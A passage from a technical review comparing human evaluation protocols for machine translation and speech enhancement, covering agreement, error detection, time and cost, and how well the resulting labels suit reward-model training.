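| Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

They conclude that both side-by-side formats improve agreement. That is reasonable for side-by-side MQM in German, but plain side-by-side choice raised agreement by only 0.020 in one language pair and 0.006 in the other, with no margins of error reported. All the agreement figures are low. An alpha of 0.24 means that raters disagreed about three quarters as often as expected by chance.

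The Chinese–English figures also leave out one rater, who had marked far more errors than the others. This reduced the data to 220 segments.

Raters agreed less when they only had to choose, and Song and colleagues suggest this was because raters had to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, without written error marks to help. Two raters who notice the same mistranslation and the same awkward phrase can still pick different winners because they weigh the two problems differently. Combining accuracy and style in one choice may therefore make preference labels noisier as well as harder to interpret.

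Agreement also seems to depend on segment length. In the shortest third of segments, alpha for the plain choice was 0.30 in Chinese–English and 0.31 in English–German, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for MQM. In the longest third of the German data, where segments averaged 129 words, alpha was 0.16 for the plain choice and 0.23 for MQM. Each third of the German data has only about 35 segments, so this could be noise, but it is still a reason for caution about plain choices between long chatbot answers.

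Side-by-side marking had a much clearer effect on how consistently raters marked the same error. If two translations contain the same mistranslation and a rater marks it as major in one but overlooks it in the other, their scores differ by 5 points despite the shared error.

When both translations contained the same error, raters using ordinary MQM marked it in both 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% of the time for English–German. With side-by-side MQM, the rates were 68% and 79%.

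Seeing both translations at once probably explains only part of this improvement, because consistency also rose for translations that never appeared on the same screen. That rise, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German, was about half the gain. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations refined the raters' standards more generally, but another year of practice could have had the same effect.

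Inconsistent marking affects preference labels derived from separate MQM scores. About 7% of pairs tied under ordinary MQM, compared with 17% and 12% under side-by-side MQM. Some translations presumably won under ordinary MQM because the rater marked a shared error only in the other translation.

The choice of format changes many individual labels. Ordinary MQM agreed with relative ranking on only 55% of segment pairs on average, even though the same people made both judgments. Side-by-side MQM agreed with relative ranking on 63%. Without an independent standard, these figures do not show which format was right more often.

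Relative ranking did better on whole systems, ordering nine of the ten system pairs the same way as both forms of MQM. The exception was a German pair with very similar translations, where raters called a tie 37% of the time and the remaining preference was not significant. Song and colleagues warn that the coarse scale can hide subtle differences.

That warning looks too strong given the study's own significance tests. At the 5% level, relative ranking found a significant difference in eight of the ten system pairs, while each form of MQM found one in six. Relative ranking also showed a clear preference in both Chinese–English pairs that ordinary MQM failed to separate. It is a good use of annotation time for a developer who wants to know which system people prefer, although a shared taste for smooth prose could produce equally clear results.

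### More accuracy errors when translations appear together

The formats also produced different records of accuracy, at least for Chinese–English:

| Errors marked in Chinese–English | MQM | Side-by-side MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Major accuracy errors | 2,120 | 3,027 |
| Minor accuracy errors | 1,588 | 1,198 |
| All errors | 13,275 | 9,779 |
| Accuracy errors as a share of all errors | 28% | 43% |

Raters marked about a quarter fewer errors in total but 43% more major accuracy errors. In English–German, the number of major accuracy errors barely changed, from 1,652 to 1,695.

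Seeing a second translation could help a rater notice a loss of meaning. For example, a rater might see nothing wrong with "the company closed three plants" until they read "thirty plants" in the translation next to it. Song and colleagues think comparison is especially useful when only one translation contains the error. They also suggest that accuracy is a bigger challenge between Chinese and English than between related languages such as English and German.

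Some of the increase comes from relabelling. Among the errors marked in both formats, 724 moved into the accuracy category and 133 moved out of it, a net gain of 591. Terminology was the largest source, with 356. Accuracy errors rose by only 517 in total, so if these counts cover the same annotations, relabelling could account for all of that rise.

Song and colleagues nevertheless say that relabelling explains only part of the rise in *major* accuracy errors. They checked 50 segments from one system and found many accuracy errors that raters had not marked at all under ordinary MQM. The sample shows that side-by-side comparison can reveal missed errors, but not how often it does, because they chose the system with the largest increase.

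With 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the total accuracy penalty in Chinese–English rises by about a third, even though the translations and raters are the same. Fidelity scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable.

If the additional errors are real, annotators using ordinary MQM have been missing serious losses of meaning, and researchers routinely use their ratings as the standard for judging cheaper protocols. Side-by-side MQM may then be worth the extra time. For Chinese–English, annotators took 20% longer and marked 43% more major accuracy errors, so they spent 16% less time per major accuracy error. For English–German, that time rose by about 17%.

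### Several outputs on one screen

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether marking gets faster when raters see more outputs at once. In the main experiment with contrastive ESA, professional translators judged English–Japanese translations from nine machine systems and one human. The 97 source segments came from news, social media screenshots and narrated videos. The researchers added two duplicate translations to check whether each rater's judgments were consistent. Each rater saw all twelve translations of a document, one, two, three or four at a time.

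| Outputs on screen | Time per translated segment | Time for all outputs of a segment | Errors marked per translated segment | Average gap between two raters' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 78 s | 1.9 | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 111 s | 1.3 | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 161 s | 1.5 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 237 s | 1.6 | 19.0 points |

The third column is the second multiplied by the number of outputs, and it shows that the saving shrinks with each output added. A second output took 33 more seconds, a third took another 50, and a fourth took another 76, almost as long as judging one output alone. If raters saved time only by reading the source once, each added output should have taken about the same time. Keeping several translations in mind evidently also takes time. When Zouhar and colleagues asked six raters how many outputs they could handle at once, the answers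 ranged from two to four.

The researchers recommend showing three outputs side by side, which took 31% less time per segment than showing one. The saving was 47% for news, but for social media posts three outputs took about as long per segment as one (55.7 seconds against 55.4). The published margins of error for these times are a few tenths of a second at most, which is implausibly small for people who pause and reread, so it remains unclear whether three outputs are faster than two.

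Raters who saw three outputs also marked 21% fewer errors per segment than those who saw one. The time saving shrinks from 31% to 13% when measured per marked error. The raters with three outputs may have skipped real errors, or the raters with one may have marked harmless phrases that looked suspicious in isolation. Which of these happened matters a lot for training data meant to show where an output is unfaithful.

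Zouhar and colleagues describe the 31% as a saving over standard ESA, but they measured it against contrastive ESA with one output. Contrastive ESA also has new guidelines, a tutorial, and a scale in steps of 5 with score descriptions. In a separate, smaller experiment testing those changes, contrastive ESA with one output took 167.3 seconds per segment and standard ESA took 151.0.

The new interface by itself was thus 11% slower. If the same slowdown applies in the main experiment, the time saving over standard ESA with three outputs is about 24%. Some of the slowdown might disappear with practice, since the raters had used ESA before but not the new version. The new interface also had benefits, as raters marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and the average gap between two raters fell from 15.9 points to 13.4.

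Agreement between raters improved in the main experiment, but not by enough to make a single score dependable. With three outputs on screen, two raters still differed by 17.0 points on average, while the best and worst systems were only 18.7 points apart in average score. Raters did not become more consistent with themselves. The average gap between a rater's two scores for a duplicate was 9.7 points with one output on screen, 14.1 with two, and 10.5 with three.

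Showing several outputs together might also distort their scores. The researchers compared scores for the same translation next to stronger and weaker neighbours and found that stronger ones lowered its score by about half a point on average, while very similar ones had little effect. That difference is trivial compared with a 17-point gap between raters, and random placement should spread it fairly evenly across systems. In a preference label, the bias would mostly exaggerate the winner's lead rather than change the winner.

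For reward models, the number of comparisons each screen yields matters most. Scoring two outputs gives one comparison and takes 111 seconds. Scoring three gives three comparisons, at 54 seconds each, and scoring four gives six, at 40 seconds each. Four outputs per screen therefore takes the least time per comparison, though not per output. However, comparisons from one screen are not independent, like any comparisons derived from scores.

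Together, the studies give a rough estimate of how long contrastive ESA takes compared with a plain choice. Two separate ESA annotations take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as one choice. Showing both outputs on one screen cuts that time by 29%, and the slower interface then adds 11%, so contrastive ESA takes about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as a choice. Because this estimate multiplies ratios from four experiments with different raters and languages, it can justify running a pilot but is too uncertain to use in a budget.

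Contrastive ESA may also separate fidelity from fluency better than the original ESA. The original guidelines allow raters to mark a major error when text is merely hard to read. The contrastive guidelines define minor errors as stylistic problems and other imperfections that leave the core message intact, and major errors as those that confuse the meaning or misrepresent the source. Raters must mark any unsupported addition as major. A count of major errors should therefore be closer to a count of fidelity errors, although "confusing wording" still counts as major. Zouhar and colleagues did not test this, and the 0–100 score still combines meaning with naturalness.

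### Contrastive annotation at WMT

WMT has since adopted the contrastive format for its annual evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that in 2025 professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people evaluated, and MQM for those two. For 2026, WMT announced a contrastive human evaluation of 23 translation directions, with whole documents as context (WMT, 2026). WMT calls the method contrastive ESA on its page for the automatic evaluation task (WMT, 2026). The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

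"Dynamic" refers to how the organisers distribute the work. In earlier years they used automatic scores to drop weak systems before any person saw the translations. For 2026 they planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and to adjust the sampling as results came in. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes one such method, which is built into the annotation tool they chose. It mostly assigns translations from the systems currently leading and occasionally picks one at random.

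Concentrating on the leading systems is an efficient way to find the best one. It would be less suitable for collecting reward-model data, because a reward model also needs examples of bad outputs to learn what to penalise.

The tool can also affect annotation time. Zouhar and Kocmi had ten bilingual speakers annotate 540 translations with ordinary ESA, switching between Pearmut and Appraise, the older WMT tool. An item took 124 seconds in Pearmut and 145 in Appraise, or 14% less time in Pearmut. Each figure has a margin of error of around 20 seconds, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger. A fair comparison of protocols would at least run both in the same software.

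The Japanese experiment gives a rough idea of what contrastive annotation would cost at a larger scale. At 53.7 seconds per item, a hypothetical campaign of 100,000 items would take about 1,500 hours, or roughly $45,000 at an assumed $30 an hour. That estimate would be too low if the translations contained many more errors than the 1.5 per segment that raters marked in the experiment. With five errors per item, at 35.3 seconds per marked error (the rate with three outputs on screen), the campaign would take about 4,900 hours, or roughly $147,000.

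Much of the 2026 WMT material was probably slower to judge than plain text. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that entered a system, reports 3,277 documents for 16 of the language pairs, 2,706 of which came with a video or screenshot. Raters judged those translations against the video or screenshot rather than the text alone. In the Japanese experiment, narrated videos took longer to judge than news or social media posts, regardless of how many outputs were on screen.

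Reusing these labels to train a reward model for fidelity would require some care. In 2026, WMT attached instructions to the source texts, such as using a formal tone, following a glossary or preserving a file's structure, and it counts failures to follow them as translation errors. Annotators can therefore mark an error in a translation that keeps every fact but uses the wrong form of address, and contrastive ESA has no categories to distinguish that mark from one for a mistranslation.

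## Listening tests that rate speech and noise separately

Rating speech and background noise separately costs more than collecting one overall score, mainly because listeners have to replay the recording, which takes longer than rereading a phrase in a translation. The cheaper baseline is P.808, the ITU-T's procedure for crowdsourced tests, in which listeners usually give each clip one overall score from 1 to 5. P.835 adds a score for the speech and another for the background noise.

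### What a listener does in a P.835 task

Naderi and Cutler built their crowdsourced P.835 test on software they had written for P.808. A new worker answers demographic questions and takes a hearing test, which they don't have to repeat. The software then checks that the worker is wearing both earpieces and that the room is quiet enough. For the room check, the worker listens to pairs of clips and picks the better one in each, which is hard to do over background noise. The worker also trains on clips that cover the full range of the scales. The setup checks expire after 30 minutes and the training after an hour.

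The worker then rates about ten clips, listening to each one three times and giving the speech and noise scores in random order. The batch also contains a trapping question, in which a voice asks for a particular score, and a gold question, a clip so clearly good or bad that an attentive listener should rate it correctly.

These checks take paid time, but they seem to identify unreliable work. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, ran the same P.808 test five times with different workers and kept 89% of submissions. Agreement between the runs on each system's improvement over the noisy original, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.90 for submissions that passed the gold question and 0.28 for those that failed it. Part of that gap comes from the smaller number of failed submissions, since averages of fewer ratings are less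 stable.

### Why three listens cost twice as much as one

P.835 costs about twice as much per clip as P.808. It requires three listens instead of one, but both tests also have an overhead of checks and training that costs about as much per clip as one listen. A P.808 rating thus costs as much as two listens, and a P.835 rating as much as four. Halving the overhead would reduce these costs to 1.5 and 3.5 listens, a ratio of 2.3. Such savings are realistic. In the P.808 study by Naderi and Cutler, letting workers skip the room check for 30 minutes after passing it cut their total working time by 40%. In a large project with returning workers, P.835 would cost less, but its cost relative to P.808 would rise towards a factor of three.

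One way to save money is to play each clip once and ask for all three scores. Naderi and Cutler found that this greatly shortened the work but significantly changed the results. They mention it only in a footnote and don't give the size or direction of the change, so it is hard to judge whether the saving would justify the different results.

*Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024) describes a laboratory P.835 test with 160 trials in four sessions of about 20 minutes, or about 30 seconds per clip for all three scores, excluding rest periods. *Location, Location* (2021) reports that an online test of synthetic speech took an average of 8 minutes for 30 clips with a single score each, or 16 seconds per clip. These figures are consistent with a factor of two, but the recordings and settings differed too much for the comparison to be strong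 confirmation.

### Precise averages and noisy single clips

To validate the crowdsourced test, Naderi and Cutler compared its ratings with published laboratory results for twelve conditions with known amounts of noise and distortion. They collected about 86 valid votes per condition.

| Scale | Correlation with laboratory scores | Typical gap (root mean square error) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.925 | 0.73 points |
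| Noise | 0.984 | 0.51 points |
| Overall | 0.974 | 0.33 points |

These correlations are high, but the conditions ranged from clean to badly degraded, which makes high correlations easier to get. The speech scale, which matters most for fidelity, had the worst results on both measures. A gap of 0.73 points is large on a five-point scale.

Average ratings were highly repeatable. The researchers ran the test five times, on separate days with different workers, and the averages correlated at 0.99 between runs on all three scales. The test used 700 recordings in six versions, one unprocessed and five from different noise suppressors.

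They then used the test to judge a 2021 noise suppression challenge, with about 2,600 ratings per team and a 95% margin of error of 0.04 points. For $n$ independent ratings with standard deviation $s$, the margin is

$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so a margin of 0.04 implies a standard deviation of about 1.04. With that spread, the margin for a clip with five ratings would be 0.9 points, and ten ratings would only reduce it to 0.6. Getting it down to 0.25 would take about 67 ratings of the same clip. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because the 1.04 also includes real differences in quality between a team's clips.

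Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020), in *DNSMOS*, used 5 or 10 P.808 ratings per clip and found many clips whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1. When two runs covered the same clips, scores for individual clips correlated at only about 0.5, while averages over groups of clips correlated at over 0.9. Four times as many ratings per clip would raise the correlation for individual clips from 0.5 to 0.8, according to the standard formula for reliability.

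A reward model needs labels for single clips, but those labels can contain some random error. Reddy and colleagues trained an automatic scorer on about 120,000 rated clips. Its average scores for noise suppressors correlated at 0.93 with those from listeners, compared with 0.79 for the best conventional metric tested. Random errors in individual ratings partly cancel out over a training set of that size, but if listeners consistently rated damaged speech too leniently, the scorer would learn to do the same.

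### Team 37 and the price of removing noise

One entry in the 2021 challenge shows how an overall score can reward damage to speech. Naderi and Cutler fitted a formula to the challenge results and the reference conditions:

$$\text{overall} = -0.844 + 0.644 \times \text{speech} + 0.452 \times \text{noise}$$

A higher noise score means less intrusive noise. The last column below multiplies each change by its weight.

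| Scale | Unprocessed clips | Team 37 | Reported change | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.61 | 4.18 | +1.58 | +0.71 |
| Speech | 3.89 | 3.11 | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| Overall | 2.77 | 2.96 | +0.19 | +0.21 (predicted) |

Team 37's system removed a lot of noise but damaged the speech, and listeners still preferred the result on average. The formula gives speech more weight, but a one-point gain in noise reduction offsets a 0.7-point loss in speech quality. A reward model trained on the overall scores would therefore learn to score this system's output higher than the original recording and higher than the output of Team 38, which left speech and noise almost unchanged and scored 2.78 overall.

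The results cover 19 processed entries, including the organisers' baseline. Fifteen of these, including Team 37's, lowered the speech score and raised the overall score. The listeners weren't necessarily wrong, since someone on a phone call may well accept a slightly damaged voice in exchange for less traffic noise. But overall scores alone could not have revealed the damage to the speech.

Developers can also use separate scores to decide what to work on. If noise were removed completely and speech left unchanged, the formula predicts an overall score of 3.92, so any further improvement has to come from the speech. *ICASSP 2023 Speech Signal Improvement Challenge* (Cutler, Saabas and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to improve speech. In the previous year's noise suppression challenge, the speech score had been 0.70 points short of excellent and the noise score 0.30 points short.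 The top entries in the new challenge raised the speech score by more than 0.6 points.

### Paired listening

In comparison category rating, a listener hears a reference and a processed version of the same recording in random order, then rates the second against the first from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Möller and Cutler, 2021) puts the cost at roughly twice that of single-clip rating, because listeners have to hear both versions, but gives no timings to support this. If the time spent on each rating besides listening equals one listen, as the P.835 figures imply, the cost should be closer to 1.5 times that of single-clip rating.

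A P.835 rating, which gives one clip three separate scores, costs about as much as a paired judgment, and both cost about twice as much as a single-clip rating. Comparing two enhanced clips takes two P.835 ratings, which together cost 2 to 2.7 times as much as one paired judgment. With four enhanced versions of a recording, P.835 costs less, because four ratings cost as much as 16 listens, while paired judgments of all six combinations cost as much as 18 to 24.

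*Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning in crowdsourcing* (2024) calls this growth in the number of pairs the main disadvantage of preference tests. *Reproducible Subjective Evaluation* (2022) recommends saving money by scoring single clips first and using A/B tests, in which listeners choose between two versions, only where the scores are inconclusive.

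In the 2021 comparison, raters did not agree more closely when they used the paired format. They also used less of its scale, since processed clips are usually either all worse or all better than the reference. Some workers replayed the clips and then compared them in the wrong direction, which reverses the label. The researchers fixed this by playing both clips in a set order from a single player. Still, only 63% of submissions passed the checks with the new player, compared with 89% in the earlier P.808 runs.

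Paired comparisons, like other overall judgments, combine listeners' reactions to noise and to speech quality in one score, a problem that P.835's separate scales are meant to prevent. In *On Crowdsourcing-design with Comparison Category Rating for Evaluating Speech Enhancement Algorithms*, Suárez, Laroche and colleagues (2023) had 216 crowdworkers compare noisy clips with versions processed by Teams, Zoom and Amazon Chime. Some workers tended to rate the processing as an improvement and others as a deterioration. Positive scores correlated more strongly than negative scores with an automatic measure of noise (0.50 and 0.36), while negative scores correlated more strongly with the matching measure of speech quality (0.68 and 0.54). The researchers conclude that some listeners reward noise removal and others penalise damage to the voice, although the automatic measures are only indirect evidence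 of what people attended to.

### The seven-scale test of 2023

Some developers want to know how the speech is damaged as well as how much. In *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, Naderi, Cutler and Ristea (2023) asked listeners for seven scores: coloration (an unnatural tone, such as a muffled voice), discontinuity, noisiness, loudness, reverberation, speech signal and overall quality.

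They don't report times or prices. If each score required a separate listen, the test would cost four times as much as P.808 and twice as much as P.835. It probably costs less, because listeners hear the whole clip once and then enter their scores while it loops.

Its system averages correlated with P.835 results at 0.95 or more on all three shared scales. Requiring a separate listen for each scale, as P.835 does, may therefore be unnecessary for ranking systems, at least when listeners can keep hearing the clip while they answer. A timed comparison of the two designs would be useful because repeated listening accounts for most of P.835's cost.

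Correlations between repeat runs were again weaker for single clips, typically 0.76 to 0.88 for speech signal and 0.59 to 0.78 for coloration. The experts recruited to check the crowd barely agreed with one another on coloration. The extra scales help to diagnose a fault, but none of them measures whether the speaker's words were preserved.

### Clear speech with the wrong words

P.835 gives listeners no clean original for comparison, which matters more for generative enhancers than for conventional noise suppressors. A conventional suppressor filters the recording, so the damage it does is usually audible. A generative enhancer produces new speech from the noisy recording, and the result can be a clear voice saying different words. *PASE* (2025) calls changes to the words or the speaker hallucinations, and treats changed words as the more fundamental problem.

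The URGENT challenge of 2025 produced a striking case. Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, measured how accurately a speech recogniser could transcribe each system's output. Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, collected eight listener ratings per clip in four languages. Their results for T13, a purely generative system, look like this together:

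| Language | Listeners' score for T13 | Rank among 13 listed systems | Characters correct, unprocessed | Characters correct, T13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.69 | 1st | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| German | 3.23 | 3rd | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Chinese | 3.33 | 2nd | 69.3% | 20.1% |
| Japanese | 3.11 | 4th | 74.5% | 36.8% |

Chinese listeners gave nearly the best score to a system whose output the recogniser could barely transcribe. The recogniser may exaggerate the damage, because a second measure, which compares speech sounds with the clean original, fell only from 0.59 to 0.56 in Chinese. But the leading conventional system reached 0.78 on that measure and got a lower score from listeners. Sach and colleagues listened informally to some of T13's English and German output and confirmed that it hallucinated heavily.

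Both studies used P.808's question about overall quality, so neither tested the P.835 speech scale. That scale probably has the same weakness, since its listeners also don't hear the original and aren't told to check the words. Saijo and colleagues call for a new listening protocol that considers the words and the speaker's identity.

### Adding a reference or a transcript

In *AuraSE* (2026), fifteen experienced listeners compared 200 enhanced clips with the noisy originals. The instructions described changes in meaning or speaker as hallucinations. Hearing the original could help listeners notice wrong words, if they could make out the right ones through the noise. However, they gave a single score from 1 to 5 that combined content, speaker similarity, clarity, residual noise and distortion, so a low score could reflect either a wrong word or leftover noise.

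A better design for reward-model data would keep the P.835 scales and add a question about whether the words in the enhanced clip match those in a reference. By the estimate above, the P.835 ratings take the equivalent of four listens, so playing the reference once would raise the annotation cost by 25%. Playing the enhanced clip again for the new question would bring the increase to 50%.

A reference can also hide lost content. In the paired-listening study by Naderi and colleagues, a condition that simulated losing 20% of the audio packets ranked last of 48 conditions in the laboratory test without a reference, but 22nd when listeners also heard the original. The researchers suspect that the gaps disturbed listeners less because they already knew the content from the reference. Listeners should therefore probably write down or confirm the words before they hear the original.

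Full transcription is much slower than rating. *Comparison of remote experiments using crowdsourcing and laboratory experiments on speech intelligibility* (2021) describes a test designed to cover 200 words in an hour, or up to 18 seconds per word. That figure overestimates the time per word for ordinary sentences, because the listeners heard isolated words, wrote them by hand during a pause and typed them later. *Crowdsourced Multilingual Speech Intelligibility Testing* (2024) presents a crowdsourced version of a standard intelligibility test as a cost-efficient option.

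Sach and colleagues recommend reporting listener scores together with an automatic measure of intelligibility or of how well speech sounds are preserved. This check requires no extra listening. The automatic measures need a clean original, which developers have when they make noisy clips by adding noise to clean recordings. Real noisy recordings have no clean original, so someone would first have to transcribe them.

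### Listeners' language

Listeners must know the language to check the words, but knowing it also affects ordinary P.835 scores. In *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms*, Naderi, Mittag and colleagues (2020) had native English and native German speakers rate English, German and Mandarin recordings with the same kinds of degradation. Native listeners usually gave higher speech and overall scores, but noise scores did not depend on whether listeners knew the language.

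The effect was modest, as average scores for the different languages correlated at 0.97 or more. The researchers also used German listeners' scores to test which degradations differed significantly in speech quality. The conclusions for English recordings differed from those for German recordings in 12% of comparisons, and those for Mandarin differed in 8%. The researchers did not formally test the listeners' language skills. Projects that need speech scores should look for native speakers, but listeners anywhere could provide noise scores. Native speakers may also be faster, as the researchers cite an earlier study of high-quality audio in which non-native listeners took 20% longer.

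But suitable listeners can be hard to find. In the first round of the URGENT tests, Sach and colleagues accepted 82.3% of submissions for English, 62.8% for German, 41.1% for Chinese and 28.9% for Japanese. If a project pays the same for every submission, accepted or not, a usable Japanese rating costs 2.8 times as much as an English one. This is a bigger cost difference than the one between P.835 and P.808.

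*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that average scores from separate listening tests are not meaningfully comparable, because listeners judge each clip in the context of the others. In the five P.808 runs by Naderi and Cutler, subtracting the score of the unprocessed noisy recording removed the shift between runs and raised their agreement from 0.72 to 0.91. A project that pools training labels collected over several months should therefore include the unprocessed recordings in every batch and pay for the extra ratings.

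## How rater expertise and time allowed change the labels

Translation labels also depend on who does the rating, sometimes more than on the protocol. Two groups applied MQM to the same English–German translations from WMT 2023. The professionals who worked for Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the raters in the original WMT campaign marked 3.37. With the usual weights, the average penalty was 1.2 points for the first group and 7.1 for the second.

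Kocmi and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the raters. They also suspected that their own raters had skipped minor errors to save time, but this can't be the main explanation, because minor errors made up 67% of the marks in both groups. Their raters also marked fewer major errors, about 0.17 per segment compared with about 1.11 for the WMT raters. The differences in software and translation order may also have contributed.

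Only about half of the new raters' marks overlapped with a WMT mark, even though a single shared character counted as overlap, so the new raters were not just marking the most obvious errors on the longer WMT list. The study also reports 89% overlap, but it gets that figure by counting as a perfect match every segment the new raters left unmarked.

Despite this, the two groups ranked the systems almost identically. The effect on a reward model trained on the marks would be much larger, because each unmarked error becomes an example of correct text.

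One of the study's two ESA groups marked more than twice as many errors as the other but gave a higher average score, 84.5 against 81.8. Pooling the two groups' labels without adjusting for the rater would weaken the link between errors and scores.

### Three groups of raters on the same Russian translations

Popov and colleagues studied what highly qualified raters find without time pressure. Their data were 497 English segments from WMT 2024 (news, fiction, social media posts and speech), each with eight Russian translations, one by a human and seven by top-rated machine systems. Thirteen professional translators with degrees in translation or linguistics annotated all 3,976 translations. The translators had first passed an interview and an editing test that required fact-checking.

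These experts used a new protocol called RATE. The rater marks each error, picks one of eleven categories, grades the severity from 1 to 5 and explains the problem in a comment. Four categories cover errors in meaning: mistranslation, undertranslation, overtranslation and omission. The others cover matters such as grammar, style and fluency. The rater then gives the segment two scores from 1 to 100, one for accuracy and one for fluency.

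A larger group of in-house raters annotated the same translations with ESA. They were native Russian speakers with tested, advanced English, but they did not need a degree or translation experience. WMT's ESA labels came from a paid crowd of bilingual Russian speakers.

| | WMT raters, ESA | In-house raters, ESA | Experts, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 0.57 min | 2.46 min | 6.31 min |
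| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| Clusters of systems, by overall score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters of systems, by error marks | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The slower groups told more systems apart. Their labels were therefore more sensitive, but this doesn't prove that they ranked the systems correctly.

The experts spent their extra time mostly on minor errors. They took 2.6 times as long as the in-house raters and marked 40% more errors, but only 4% more major ones. The similar counts of major errors could be partly coincidental, because the two protocols define severity differently (Popov and colleagues count RATE severities 4 and 5 as major).

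The experts also earned twice the hourly wage. If in-house raters earn $30 an hour and experts $60, an ESA annotation costs $1.23 and a RATE annotation $6.31. The cost per major error is $0.73 with ESA and $3.63 with RATE. A developer who mainly wants to catch serious losses of meaning would do better with the in-house raters.

The WMT labels look much cheaper per annotation, at 28 cents, but they cost 1.29 dollars per major error because the raters marked few major errors. These prices are doubtful because WMT's time of 0.57 minutes (34 seconds) per annotation probably wasn't measured on the Russian raters. Popov and colleagues take the figure from earlier studies, and it equals the average of the raters' medians in the German ESA experiment. They also don't break it down by type of text, although they do this for their own raters' times. Their statement that the experts took about 11 times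 as long as WMT's raters therefore seems to compare different languages and texts.

### What separate accuracy and fluency scores revealed

The expert scores for five of the eight translations show what a single number would have hidden:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |
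| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 | 78.34 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 | 76.47 |

The human translation and the best machine translation, Dubformer's, have almost the same average score. Dubformer scores about 3 points higher on accuracy and 3 points lower on fluency. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machine systems may have become more accurate than human translators while remaining less fluent.

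The comparison between Yandex and GPT-4 is more worrying for reward models. Yandex has the higher average, so a model trained on the averages would learn to prefer it, even though GPT-4 is over 4 points more accurate. In 8 of the 28 pairs of translations (29%), the more accurate translation was the less fluent one, which is in line with what Shayegh and colleagues found in other WMT data.

The experts seem to have distinguished between the two scales. Accuracy scores had a Kendall correlation of −0.65 with the number of meaning errors and only −0.21 with the number of other errors. For fluency scores, the correlation was −0.27 with meaning errors and −0.61 with other errors. Because the same person marked the errors and gave the scores, these figures show that raters were self-consistent but don't show whether their ratings were correct.

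The number of omissions was the one odd exception, with almost no correlation with accuracy scores (−0.02), although the experts gave omissions an average severity of 3.58. Undertranslations were slightly rarer and equally severe on average, but their correlation was −0.21, so rarity alone doesn't explain the result. A project where missing content matters should keep the omission marks as well as the accuracy score.

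The conclusion about human translators is based on a single human translation into one language, and human translations vary a lot. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, three human references had accuracy penalties of 0.47, 0.58 and 0.91 points per segment, so a machine translation could score better than one reference and worse than another. Five of the six RATE researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among the eight, though it ranked sixth for accuracy.

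### Separating expertise from time and instructions

Popov and colleagues suggest that the choice of raters may matter even more than the protocol. Consistent with this, the number of marked errors rose fivefold between two groups that both used ESA, but only 40% between the in-house raters and the experts, who used a different protocol.

But the two ESA groups also worked under different conditions. The in-house raters saw all eight translations of a segment together, had extra examples of Russian errors in their guidelines, and could highlight missing content in the source. The experts differed from them in qualifications, pay, error categories and severity scale. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison required the same people to use every protocol, which they could not afford.

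In the Japanese ESA experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, new guidelines and a new interface raised the number of marked errors by 25%. That is far less than the gaps between groups of raters in German and Russian, so the extra guidance in the Russian study probably doesn't explain most of the fivefold difference.

The effect of time is harder to isolate because the study did not assign raters different time limits. Careful raters may take longer, in which case giving careless raters more time would do little. Marking an error also takes time. In the German data, *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* reports correlations of only 0.04 for ESA and 0.06 for MQM between the number of errors marked in a segment and the time spent on it. Breaks make the recorded times noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but these figures give little support to the idea that spending longer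 on a segment leads to more marks.

The difference in rating time between the Russian groups was larger on long segments. News segments had about three times as many words and punctuation marks as social media posts (about 53 versus 18). The experts took 3.7 times as long on news segments as on posts (14.39 minutes versus 3.84), while the in-house raters took twice as long (3.57 minutes versus 1.80). The in-house raters may have checked long segments less thoroughly, or the experts may have spent more time on context and facts that a short post does not require.

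The experts' marks covered only 65% of the in-house raters' marks, and the in-house marks covered 52% of the experts'. When Popov and colleagues had the in-house group annotate everything three times, the average overlap between two of those raters was 59%, so an expert and an in-house rater agreed about as well as two in-house raters did. Some of the in-house marks that the experts didn't match must be false alarms and others real errors that the experts missed, but the overlap figures don't show which are which.

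Three in-house annotations take about 7.4 minutes, slightly longer than one expert annotation, and cost $3.69 at the wages assumed earlier. Averaging them made the scores more stable and moved the system ranking slightly closer to the experts' ranking, but did not increase the number of clusters.

### How much recorded ESA times vary

If the protocol determined the cost, different campaigns should report similar times for ESA. They do not, and the differences are larger than the one between ESA and MQM:

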